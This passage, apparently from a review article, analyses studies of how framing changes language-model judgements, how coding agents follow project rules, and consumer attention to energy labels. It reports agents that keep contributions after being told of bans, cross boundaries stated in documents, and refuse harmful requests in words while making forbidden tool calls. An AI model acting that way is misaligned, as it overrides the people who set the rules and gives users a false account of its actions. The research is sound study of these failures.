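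The 24.3% figure is an average over two rewrites, only one of which changed the narrator. That rewrite replaced "I" with "the main person", and 27.3% of verdicts changed. The other kept "I" and only removed references to Reddit and its slang, so that "Am I the asshole?" became "Am I at fault?", and 21.3% of verdicts changed. The labels the models chose from also changed, from the forum's abbreviations to plainer phrases about being in the wrong. Much of the effect may therefore come from the vocabulary of the forum and the labels rather than from the change of narrator. A cleaner test would change "I" to "she" and nothing else.

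These are grade (c) pairs. Two reviewers agreed that all 100 rewrites they checked preserved the main conflict, but details can still change. In one published example, an ex-boyfriend who had given the narrator a gaming chair became "their partner", which could matter to a reader deciding who should keep the chair.

Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, and verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody were the least stable. Over half of the flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all. In one post, a man whose girlfriend got anxious from caffeine had questioned her decision to drink tea. After a rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. The new sentence adds information about his attitude, so changing the verdict is not necessarily a mistake.

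Verdicts also depended on how the question was asked. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts changed. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%. Over a larger sample that included rewritten posts, verdicts from structured ways of asking agreed only 67.6% of the time. They conclude that how the question is asked matters more than how the story is told. That comparison is unreliable because they chose this sample to contain equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. It therefore had far more of the verdicts that change easily than the full set, where over half of verdicts blamed only the other party.

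### A vote on who survives

The largest effect comes from a much shorter text. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, told 82 models from 11 families that people were voting between options A and B, and asked which they would choose if they were a living person. Anyone who chooses A is meant to survive, while those who choose B die if they are in the minority. With one wording, the models chose B in 4.3% of trials, and with another they chose it in 68.8%.

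Wang and Zhang call the wordings logically equivalent and give a table of outcomes to prove it, but the table includes outcomes that the wordings leave out.

| Your choice | Majority choice | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | You survive | Not stated |
| A | B | You survive | You survive |
| B | A | You die | You die |
| B | B | Not stated | You survive |

The first wording states that anyone who chooses A will survive, but omits that everyone lives if B wins. The second states that everyone lives if B wins, but omits that people who choose A are safe if A wins. A reader can guess the missing outcome in each case, as Wang and Zhang did, but can't derive it. The texts also cover a tie differently. They are grade (c) at best, and their omissions resemble those in the original disease problem, where completing the descriptions removed more than half of the effect among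 people.

Some of the 64.5-point difference may therefore reflect sensible responses to different stated facts, because only the first wording makes A obviously safe and only the second gives an obvious reason to choose B. Stating all four outcomes in both wordings would show how much of the effect remains. Because the models could reply only with a letter, the results don't show whether they had worked out the missing outcomes.

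The size of the effect varied greatly. The three Mistral models never chose B with the first wording and always chose it with the second. The three DeepSeek models chose B 25% of the time with the first wording and 35% with the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wang and Zhang identify the models only by family, so their results can't show whether newer versions are less affected by wording.

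### "Should" and "should not"

Adding the word "not" seems to be a stricter test. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The models had to agree or disagree with the statement that he should rob the store, or with the statement that he should not.

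They tested eight models from American companies (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, and Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning) and four from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-8B). The other four (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini) were small models that anyone can download.

| Group | Agreed that someone should act | Agreed that they should not | Total |
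|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Chinese companies | 37% | 79% | 116% |
| Small downloadable models | 24% | 23% | 47% |

If a model consistently takes one side of each dilemma, the two percentages should add up to 100. The first two groups come fairly close on average, though they could still be far off on individual dilemmas. American models endorsed the robbery in 40% of answers to "should" but rejected "should not" in 98% of answers to that wording.

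The small models usually disagreed with both statements. Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not rob" as endorsing robbery, so by their measure endorsement rose from 24% to 77% when "not" was added. But a model could produce the same figures without favouring robbery if it ignored the word "not" or tended to answer "disagree" to any question.

The statements are not exact opposites either, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can consistently reject both "he should" and "he should not." Two people checked whether this explained the results by reading 198 of the models' answers and the reasons given. Only one answer treated the act as optional, so this probably explains very little of the effect.

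When they read the answers, the researchers found a bigger problem with the scores. Of 102 answers scored as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the act, and in 25 of these the model's reasons opposed it. The models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before writing their reasons, so some chose one side and then argued for the other. After adjusting for how they had picked the sample, the researchers found that 34% of answers to "should" and 26% of answers to "should not" actually supported the act. This gap is far smaller than the one in the small models' raw scores, and it is in the opposite direction.

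Elkins and Chun also report a 76-point swing among the small models, from 24% to 100%. The comparison is between "he should rob the store" and a sentence saying that he should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store. The second sentence adds a goal and a condition as well as a "not", so the comparison can't isolate the effect of negation.

### Remedies

Letting a model reason before it answers may make it less sensitive to wording. Across all of Elkins and Chun's wordings, Grok 4.1's endorsement varied by an average of 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 with it. In Wang and Zhang's vote, the gap between the wordings was about 76 points in trials without visible reasoning and 25 in trials with it. The two sets of trials may have included different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The models that reasoned were more consistent mainly because they chose A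 under both wordings, which does not help the people who chose B.

Reasoning helped less with the Reddit posts. Four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. When models rechecked their conclusions under all three ways of asking, their verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked them. Models tended to recheck the same posts, which suggests that those posts were harder to judge, so the rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement.

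Another approach makes the model consider the opposite wording. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, developed a method with these steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite framing, for example by asking who is bad at something instead of who is good at it.
3. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly.
4. It revises its first answer to follow the guideline.

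DeFrame was tested on eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. One test describes two people from different social groups and asks a question that the story doesn't answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". The researchers measured how far wrong answers leaned towards stereotypes, and how much this differed between positive and negative questions. DeFrame reduced that difference by 92% on average, and the overall bias by 93%.

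For Llama 3.1 8B, they also added the steps one at a time. The table shows the size of the gap between positive and negative questions, in points on the test's bias scale.

| Method | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Revise the answer | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Also write a guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Also consider the opposite framing | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

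Simply asking the model to revise its answer produced most of the improvement for disability and race. Considering the opposite framing helped further with disability but made little difference to the other two. The full method needs four calls to the model per question, which makes it slower and more expensive.

Lim and colleagues tested models on social stereotypes, and their method may work less well on moral dilemmas. A model could close the gap in their test by always answering "unknown", which is correct for every question they used, but a dilemma rarely has such a safe answer. Elkins and Chun suggest asking a model both the "should" and "should not" versions of a question and warning the user if the answers conflict, but they have not tested whether this helps.

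These methods can reveal or reduce inconsistency, but they don't search the case for facts the model has missed. If a model overlooked the week that Paul's van spent at the garage, changing "Should Dora report him?" to "Should Dora stay silent?" wouldn't direct it to that fact.

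## Tests of language models: how the wording and placement of a rule change compliance

In the moral cases, the models had to work out what mattered. In other studies, researchers tell an AI agent outright by giving it a rule. They vary the rule's wording or position and compare how often the agent complies. Most of these studies test coding agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks by editing files and running commands.

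### Where an agent finds its rules

A coding agent works through a harness, the program that assembles the model's input and carries out its commands. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists six places where the agent can find instructions.

| Place | Usual author | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Harness default | Maker of the harness | Fixed instructions that users usually can't edit |
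| System prompt | Developer of the particular system | The agent's role and general behaviour |
| Tool description | Author of the tool | What the tool does and how to use it |
| Skill description | Author of the skill | When to use a ready-made procedure, and its rules |
| Project file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | People who run the project | The project's own conventions |
| User message | User | The current request |

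Project files are the easiest to study because many are public. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects and found that 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. Among those with a file, the median length of the instructions was 818 words, and nearly all contained at least one rule. Most projects prohibited something, but prohibitions made up only 15.8% of an average project's directives, and 74.0% of directives came without a reason. Language models classified the instructions, and their classifications matched each other much more closely than they matched a human reviewer's.

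In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) studied 57,640 prompts that programmers had written into ordinary software. About 31% contained a negative instruction. Conditional instructions were rarer, making up 2.9% of all individual instructions.

Developers word similar rules differently. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents, quotes several rules against doing more than the user asked. Claude Code's prompt says not to make improvements "beyond what was asked", Mistral Vibe's says "When fixing X, leave Y alone", and OpenCode's says "Never create files unless they're absolutely necessary". These are grade (c) equivalents at best, since only the last mentions creating files. If one agent keeps to its task better than another, the wording of the rule is only one possible reason.

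Small changes to a prompt can matter, as Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 for formatting choices such as spacing and punctuation. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested newer models on ten variants of each of 541 requests. GPT-5 fulfilled 95.9% of the original requests, but succeeded on all ten variants only about 78% of the time. This drop is weak evidence that wording affects compliance, because a model that failed at random on 4.1% of requests would pass all ten variants only 66% of the time. Some variants also changed the task, for example by asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400.

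### One rule in four wordings

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*. They took 86 programming tasks from 10 projects and added one rule as the last line of each project file. The rule required the marker comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function the agent added or modified. They wrote the rule in four ways and ran each version three times per task. They tested four models, two Claude models in Claude Code and two others in a harness called qwen-code.

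| Wording | The rule, shortened | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Add the marker to every function you add or modify | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Reasoned | The same, because our audit system uses it to find functions that agents touched | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional | If you add or modify a function, add the marker | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
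| Prohibitive | Never add or modify a function without the marker | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The percentages are compliance rates. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent had added or modified carried the marker.

The direct, conditional and prohibitive wordings are equivalent at grade (a), at least as the researchers meant them. An agent breaks each one exactly when it adds or modifies a function and leaves out the marker. The reasoned wording also contains a fact about the audit system, so it isn't strictly equivalent to the others.

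Opus 5 complied significantly less often with the conditional wording than with the direct and reasoned ones, and no other difference was significant. Sonnet 5 complied about four times as often with the direct wording as with the prohibitive one, and all the differences between its wordings were significant. Giving a reason lowered compliance for Sonnet 5 but tripled it for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never complied, so its results can't show whether wording matters.

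Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook conditional rules more easily because they first have to judge whether their own action meets the condition. But all four wordings apply only to functions that the agent adds or modifies, so the agent has to make this judgement with each of them. Perhaps the word "if" makes the rule sound less likely to apply, much as calling a cup "half empty" suggests that it used to be full.

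The explanation also doesn't account for the prohibitive wording, which three of the four models followed least often. This may be because the wording is ambiguous. "Never modify a function without the marker" can mean that the agent must add the marker when it modifies a function, or that it must leave alone any function that doesn't already have the marker. The second reading would make most of the tasks impossible, so an agent that read the rule this way might well ignore it.

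Tsuchida and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one sentence for each style, so an effect of that sentence's particular wording could be mistaken for an effect of the style. Testing several prohibitive sentences, including some without the ambiguity, would help distinguish these effects. The 86 tasks also came from only 10 projects, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

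The strict scoring probably enlarges the differences. If an agent marks each of a session's five functions independently with a probability of 95.2%, it will mark all five in about 78% of sessions. At 91.5%, it will mark all five in about 64%. A gap like the one between the direct and conditional wordings for Opus 5 could therefore come from a difference of less than four percentage points per function.

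The marker is also a trivial requirement with no moral weight, so an agent might take less care with it than with a rule that protects somebody's private data. Because the study recorded only what the agents did, it can't show whether an agent that omitted the marker failed to notice the rule, gave it too little weight or failed to act on it.

Other changes of wording make a rule stronger or weaker. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compared seven verbs at several levels of enforcement. Depending on the level, Grok complied with a rule that used "expects" in 92% to 100% of runs, and with one that used "encourages" in 0% to 92%. These are different rules, since someone who is only encouraged to do something may decline. GPT-OSS complied in every run with all seven verbs, but gpt-oss-120b followed the marker rule in at most a fifth of sessions, so a model's compliance with one kind of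 rule is evidently a poor guide to its compliance with another.

### Length, position and contradiction

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, earlier used almost the same marker to test where a rule should go. The rule required `// @tracked` as the first line of every new or modified function in a TypeScript project, and McMillan scored each function separately. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

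| What varied | Versions | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the project file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position in a 250-line file | Five positions, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A further analysis gave positive evidence that length and contradiction made no difference. The evidence is weaker for position and number of files, where effects of up to about six percentage points remain possible.

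Only the change of position is a strict invariance test, because it reorders the sentences without changing them, while the other changes add text. It is grade (a), assuming that no sentence depends on the one before it. The null result for contradiction is surprising, because the second file contained an instruction to keep such comments out of function bodies. The agent may have treated the marker as an exception, or it may have given the instruction little weight.

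In the comparison runs, which left out the rule, none of the 1,669 functions that agents wrote had the marker. So an agent that marked some functions must have registered the rule. If it left others unmarked, it probably failed to apply a rule it had already used, like the students who could recite every rule of Zhang and Norman's puzzles but still broke some.

McMillan found a sign of this within sessions. The odds of a marker fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function the agent wrote. If the chance of a marker started at 70%, it would fall to about 57% after ten more functions.

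```
odds at 70%:              0.70 / 0.30      ≈ 2.33
after ten more functions: 2.33 × 0.944^10  ≈ 1.31
as a probability:         1.31 / 2.31      ≈ 57%
```

This average combines tasks with very different results. When agents built a page of charts, the share of interface components with the marker fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the 16th to 23rd. When they built a login system, the share did not decline steadily. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and recommends that others try to replicate it.

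The task also mattered more than anything McMillan changed in the files. Agents marked 71.3% of functions when building the page of charts, but 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. Wording may also matter more than position, since Tsuchida and colleagues found gaps of up to 54 points for one model. But they used newer models and a stricter score than McMillan, and neither study varied both wording and position.

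### The same rule from a different source

Moving a rule from, say, the user's message to the description of a tool is a bigger change than moving it within a file. Huang and colleagues tested this bigger change in a pilot experiment with nine older models. They wrote four pairs of conflicting rules, put the two rules of each pair in different places, and recorded which one the agent followed. They then swapped the places to separate the effect of placement from how easy each rule was to follow.

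Rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's message did equally well, each with an average rank of 2.22 out of five. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78, and skill descriptions last at 4.56. The user's message comes last in the input, so it should have ranked first on its own if agents simply favoured whatever they had read most recently. Only six of the nine models reproduced the overall ranking individually.

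These results are more about how models weigh and act on rules than whether they notice them. Moving a rule changes who seems to have issued it without changing its meaning, and a sensible agent might prioritize the user's wishes over those of a tool's developer. The pilot also measured only which of two conflicting rules a model followed. A model that usually follows the user's message over a rule might still comply fully with that rule when nothing conflicts with it.

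### Rules that oppose a model's habits

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on 60 longer coding jobs, with 256 different rules. Each rule stayed in one suitable place, so the experiment can't show the effect of moving it. Its main contribution is the point that an agent can comply with a rule without noticing it, as when an agent that runs tests out of habit obeys "always run the tests".

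The researchers identified such habits by rerunning tasks without the rule and recording what the models did. Where this evidence was missing, they relied on earlier judgements. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%. All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed their usual behaviour, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

An ordinary compliance rate therefore overstates how well an agent follows rules. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because another language model helped to judge 86.8% of the results, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62.1% of a small sample. In the results that a program could check without a judge, the gap averaged 13.1 points, though those results covered a different mix of rules.

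### Do prohibitions fade?

Prohibitions often oppose habits, since people rarely forbid what nobody would do. Gamage (2026) argues in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that models gradually stop following prohibitions in long conversations but continue to follow requirements. In each test, a model investigated a simulated website fault. It read a file with eight formatting rules on its second turn and had to write a detailed report between the fifth and 25th turns.

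Gamage recorded per-rule results for four models. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules almost perfectly throughout. The table gives compliance for the other three models when the report came on the fifth turn and on the 25th.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
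| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Most of the decline in compliance comes from one rule, the ban on bullet points. Mistral also broke the ban on code blocks more often as conversations grew longer, but compliance with the other prohibitions changed little. Qwen often left out the required audit tag even in short conversations. The results don't support a general law that models stop following prohibitions as conversations grow longer but keep following requirements.

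A simpler explanation is that models habitually use bullet points and code blocks in technical reports but can easily avoid the word "however". This would fit Huang and colleagues' finding about rules that oppose habits. Copying may also play a part. When a model begins one answer with "STATUS:", it can copy that opening in the next, but an answer without bullet points gives it nothing to copy. If it uses a bullet point by mistake, later answers may repeat it. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish copying from weakening attention to the rules, and recommends restating prohibitions every seven to ten turns.

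In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, rules that required an action or a minimum amount of something were almost as easy to follow as prohibitions and upper limits. Models failed on 23.8% of the chances to break the first kind of rule and 20.8% of the chances to break the second. The first kind still accounted for 77.1% of all failures and the second for only 20.8%, largely because the jobs contained more than three times as many chances to break the first kind.

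Neither study compared a requirement with a prohibition that had the same content. Tsuchida and colleagues did, and found that negative wording can lower compliance. But even their prohibitive wording required the agent to add something, so their result doesn't show whether agents find it harder to refrain from an action than to perform one.

### Rules that nobody points out

An agent can only follow a rule it has read, and some rules are in files it never opens. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may offer to improve, now have rules about AI contributions. Some ban them, and others require contributors to disclose AI use or run certain checks. An agent can't safely guess these rules from common practice. Zarzycki found that among projects with rules for the notes attached to saved changes, more forbade crediting AI than required it, while rules for the descriptions of proposed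 changes more often required disclosure.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, asked four agents to fix problems in 49 such projects and prepare their work for submission. In the unaided runs, the agents had to find the rules themselves. Other runs added a sentence to AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically. The sentence was either a general reminder that contributions must comply with the project's AI policy or the exact text of the rule. Agents that had broken a rule in the unaided runs later received a message naming the rule and asking them to correct the violation.

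| Rule and help given | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute: unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| General reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| After feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose the use of AI: unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| General reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| Rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
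| After feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |

The project contained the rule whether or not the researchers also quoted it in AGENTS.md. Agents could therefore reach the same conclusions in the unaided and quoted versions, but in the unaided version they had to search for the rule, just as shoppers in the online fridge shop had to click to see energy classes. Agents opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of the 347 unaided runs (3.5%), and they hadn't opened it in 242 of the 248 runs with violations.

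Many violations of the disclosure rule evidently occurred because agents had not noticed it. Quoting the rule raised compliance considerably for three of the four agents, while the general reminder helped only two. Even after feedback, GPT-5.3-Codex often named the wrong company as the maker of the AI it was using, which the researchers counted as a violation.

Rules about running checks gave a different pattern. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of unaided runs and 8% of runs with the rule quoted in AGENTS.md. It always ran them after feedback, so it was capable of running them. Each figure comes from only about 25 to 30 runs, so the small difference between 4% and 8% could easily be due to chance.

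Agents rarely refused, even when they had been shown the rule. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases after a message told it about the ban and asked it to withdraw. Without help, no agent obeyed rules that reserved a step for a human, though each agent had only nine or ten usable runs. Failure to notice the rule can't plausibly explain noncompliance after such a message, so the agents must have given the rule too little weight or failed to act on it.

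Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions to extend their work but resist instructions to undo it. It may matter as much that a ban conflicts with the user's request for a contribution, whereas a disclosure rule doesn't. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the user ask the agent to leave out the disclosure, so that the disclosure rule also conflicts with the request.

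The test for refusal was also strict. The agents worked on private copies, and preparing a contribution counted as submitting it. An agent that drafted a fix and warned its user about the ban would have failed, even though the user could still decide not to send the fix. This strictness can't explain the results after feedback, when the message included an explicit request for a withdrawal.

Two other tests found similar failures. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), agents received workplace requests that would cross a boundary if carried out in full. When a document stated the boundary, agents that failed were more likely to have found the document and followed the request anyway than to have missed the document. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that models usually stop at explicit signals, such as an error message, but miss implicit ones, such as a message that would reach a wider audience than it should.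 Some models also read an explicit signal and carried on. The paper recommends that researchers separate failures to recognise a constraint from failures to honour it.

### Safety constraints left unstated

*SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared explicit and implicit safety constraints for a simulated one-armed household robot. The test contained 25 tasks with hazards such as fire, spilt water and broken objects. The explicit version of the instructions stated the constraints, while the implicit version described only the task. A run succeeded if the robot finished the task without breaking any constraint.

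| Model controlling the robot | Success, explicit constraints | Success, implicit constraints |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 28.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 20.0% | 0.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that models struggle to work out safety requirements for themselves, but the two versions don't contain the same information. One kind of constraint requires the robot to follow one action with another within a fixed number of steps, such as turning off a tap within three steps. A careful person would know to turn off the tap but couldn't guess the three-step limit, so these pairs aren't equivalent at any grade.

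Other constraints need only everyday knowledge. One requires the robot to wash a bowl before putting an apple in it, which a person might do without being told. Such pairs could be grade (b) for a model that knows why people wash bowls, though it would still have to guess that the user cared. Kim and colleagues don't report results for the two kinds of constraint separately, so we can't tell how often a model overlooked something it could have worked out.

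The success rate also mixes safety with competence. With o4-mini, the robot completed 44% of the steps towards its goals in the explicit version and 28% in the implicit one, so some of its failures may have been unfinished tasks. A fairer comparison would put the constraints in a household manual that the robot could open in every run, and would also state them in the instructions for one group of runs, as Yang and colleagues did with the contribution rules.

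## Measurements of attention and of models' internal states

A shopper who buys the less efficient of two washing machines may have failed to notice the energy figures, given them little weight or failed to act on them. The purchase alone can't show which, so researchers need other evidence. They can record what people look at before choosing. For language models, they can compare a model's verdict on an action with the action it takes, and they can examine and change the numbers the model computes as it runs.

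### Which washing machine people inspect

Mertens, Hahnel and Brosch (2020), in *This way, please*, had 179 students in Geneva choose between pairs of washing machines on a computer. Boxes hid the facts about each machine, and a student could read a fact only by moving the cursor onto its box. The program recorded how long each box stayed open. In the first session, the boxes contained each machine's price, energy and water consumption, and popularity. About two weeks later, the students faced the same choices with three translated attributes added: running costs, carbon emissions in kilograms, and a customer rating of environmental friendliness from one leaf to five.

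```
attention score = (time on efficient machine − time on the other) / total time
```

The average score rose from 0.04 to 0.07. Students spent about ten seconds reading per choice, so the efficient machine's lead in viewing time grew from roughly 0.4 seconds to 0.7. The share of choices going to the efficient machine rose much more, from 63% to 81%. Students who looked longer at a machine were more likely to choose it, but the shift in attention statistically accounted for only 13% of the effect on choices.

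A second experiment, with 701 adults in Germany, gave separate groups one translation each. The rating now used words, from "insufficient" to "excellent".

| Translation added | Change in attention score | Odds of choosing the efficient machine, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.003 | 0.9 times |
| Running costs | +0.006 | 1.6 times |
| Carbon emissions | +0.013 | 1.7 times |
| Customer rating | +0.044 | 17.3 times |

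Only the changes for the rating were statistically significant. The odds describe a typical person in a statistical model, and the raw percentages changed less. With the three translations combined, efficient choices rose from 53% to 63%.

Mertens and colleagues think the rating worked because people could evaluate it. A shopper can see which of two emissions figures is lower, but few people know whether the difference is large for a washing machine. They can tell that it is when one machine is rated "excellent" and the other "insufficient". Some people also saw monthly instalments, which gave the cheaper machine an extra point in its favour. This made no detectable difference, so people don't seem to have simply counted advantages, though some of Ungemach and colleagues' car buyers may have.

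The translations also differ in how equivalent they are to the original figures. Anyone who knows the price of electricity and water can work out the running costs, and emissions need only a different conversion rate, so both are grade (b). The rating fails every grade because nobody can derive other customers' opinions from kilowatt-hours, and some of its effect may come from the new information it contained.

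### An energy label that attracts the eyes

In *Desired and Undesired Effects of Energy Labels*, Waechter, Sütterlin and Siegrist (2015) tracked the eyes of 117 Swiss adults while they chose one of four televisions and one of four freezers. Everyone saw a table of product details, and half also saw the European Union's energy label beside each product. Half chose for themselves, and the others chose for someone who wanted to use as little energy as possible.

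The label gives an efficiency class, as a coloured letter, and the annual consumption in kilowatt-hours. A television's class depends on its power use per unit of screen area. A set with twice the screen area and twice the power use of another gets the same letter, so a buyer who wants to save energy should compare the consumption figures. The table already gave both the class and the consumption. The label mainly made them more prominent, so the two versions are close to grade (a).

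The table below shows how often people's eyes came to rest on each fact, as a share of all the places where they rested.

| Choice | Efficiency class, without and with label | Annual consumption, without and with label |
|---|---|---|
| Television for oneself | 6%, 11% | 6%, 8% |
| Television to save energy | 8%, 17% | 14%, 16% |
| Freezer for oneself | 7%, 11% | 6%, 8% |
| Freezer to save energy | 9%, 14% | 14%, 14% |

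In Waechter and colleagues' data, actual consumption kept its share of attention or gained slightly when the label was present, but the efficiency class gained more. This supports a milder claim than their conclusion that the label leads people to pay less attention to actual consumption. People who were trying to save energy looked at consumption more than at the class when there was no label, and about equally at both when there was one. Some of the increase probably occurred because the label gave people a second place to read the same facts.

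The label made no detectable difference to people's choices. With it, 19 of 57 people picked the television that used the least electricity, compared with 18 of 60 without it. Of the 59 people told to choose a television to save energy, only 24 picked the one that used the least. Given those instructions, a preference for a bigger screen can't easily explain the other 35 choices. Most participants had also looked at the consumption figure for every product, so many of them evidently saw the right number but didn't use it, perhaps because they trusted the letter more. The same people did much better with freezers, where 50 of 59 chose correctly.

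### What looking can show about noticing

If a box stays shut, the person hasn't read the fact inside it. Eye tracking gives slightly weaker evidence that someone missed a fact, because they may take in a large coloured letter without looking straight at it. An open box or a gaze that rests on a fact is harder to interpret, since people can look at something without registering it. Hults and colleagues describe a patient who carried a 15-centimetre piece of catheter for 12 years, although doctors had several chances to see it on X-rays and CT scans. Nobody tracked those doctors' eyes, so we don't know whether they looked at the fragment and missed it or never looked at that part of the image.

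The boxes also change the task by hiding colour and size until a person opens them, so they can't show whether shoppers would notice a label in a shop. They are better suited to showing which facts people return to once they know what the boxes contain.

A link between looking and choosing also doesn't show which causes the other. *Eye-Tracking Analysis of Visual Attention and Preference* describes a "gaze cascade", in which people look more and more at the option they are about to choose. The students in Geneva may therefore have looked longer at the efficient machine because they already preferred it. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because they did not control where people looked.

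Researchers can test whether gaze affects choice by controlling how long people look at each option. In an experiment in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, the computer waited until a person had looked at one randomly selected item for at least 800 milliseconds and at the other for at least 200. It then removed both items and prompted the person to choose. Pärnamets and colleagues had earlier used this method to influence people's choices in a moral task. Nobody seems to have tried it with translated attributes.

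Asking people where they looked is a poor substitute for recording their eye movements. According to *Systematic viewing in radiology*, most radiologists report that they examine images in a fixed order, but eye-movement studies fail to find one. It would be more useful to ask people what information they remember. If the people who chose the wrong television could still recall its annual energy consumption, they had noticed the number and made their mistake at a later step.

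### Models that refuse in words and act through tools

A language model with tools can issue commands, known as tool calls, that a program carries out, such as looking up a medical record or ordering a bank transfer. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in conversation also avoid acting on it when they have tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions with tools. They used fixed rules to judge whether each tool call was unsafe.

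| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call when tools were available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The versions are grade (c) at best. The tool versions mentioned specific tools, so they changed the wording as well as the means to act, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt reduced the gap in every model, but Qwen's was still 39%.

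Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, checked whether models refused a request and made a forbidden tool call in the same run. They tested six more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs with simulated tools. With a neutral system prompt, models made a forbidden call but refused in their final reply in 2% to 21% of runs on forbidden requests, depending on the model. With a prompt that stressed safety, the range was 1% to 7%.

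These cases are ambiguous because the researchers scored the reply that came after all the tool calls, so a model may have recognised the problem only once it had seen the data. In a third of the runs, a safeguard also blocked forbidden calls and notified the model, so some of the "refusals" may just have repeated that notice to the user.

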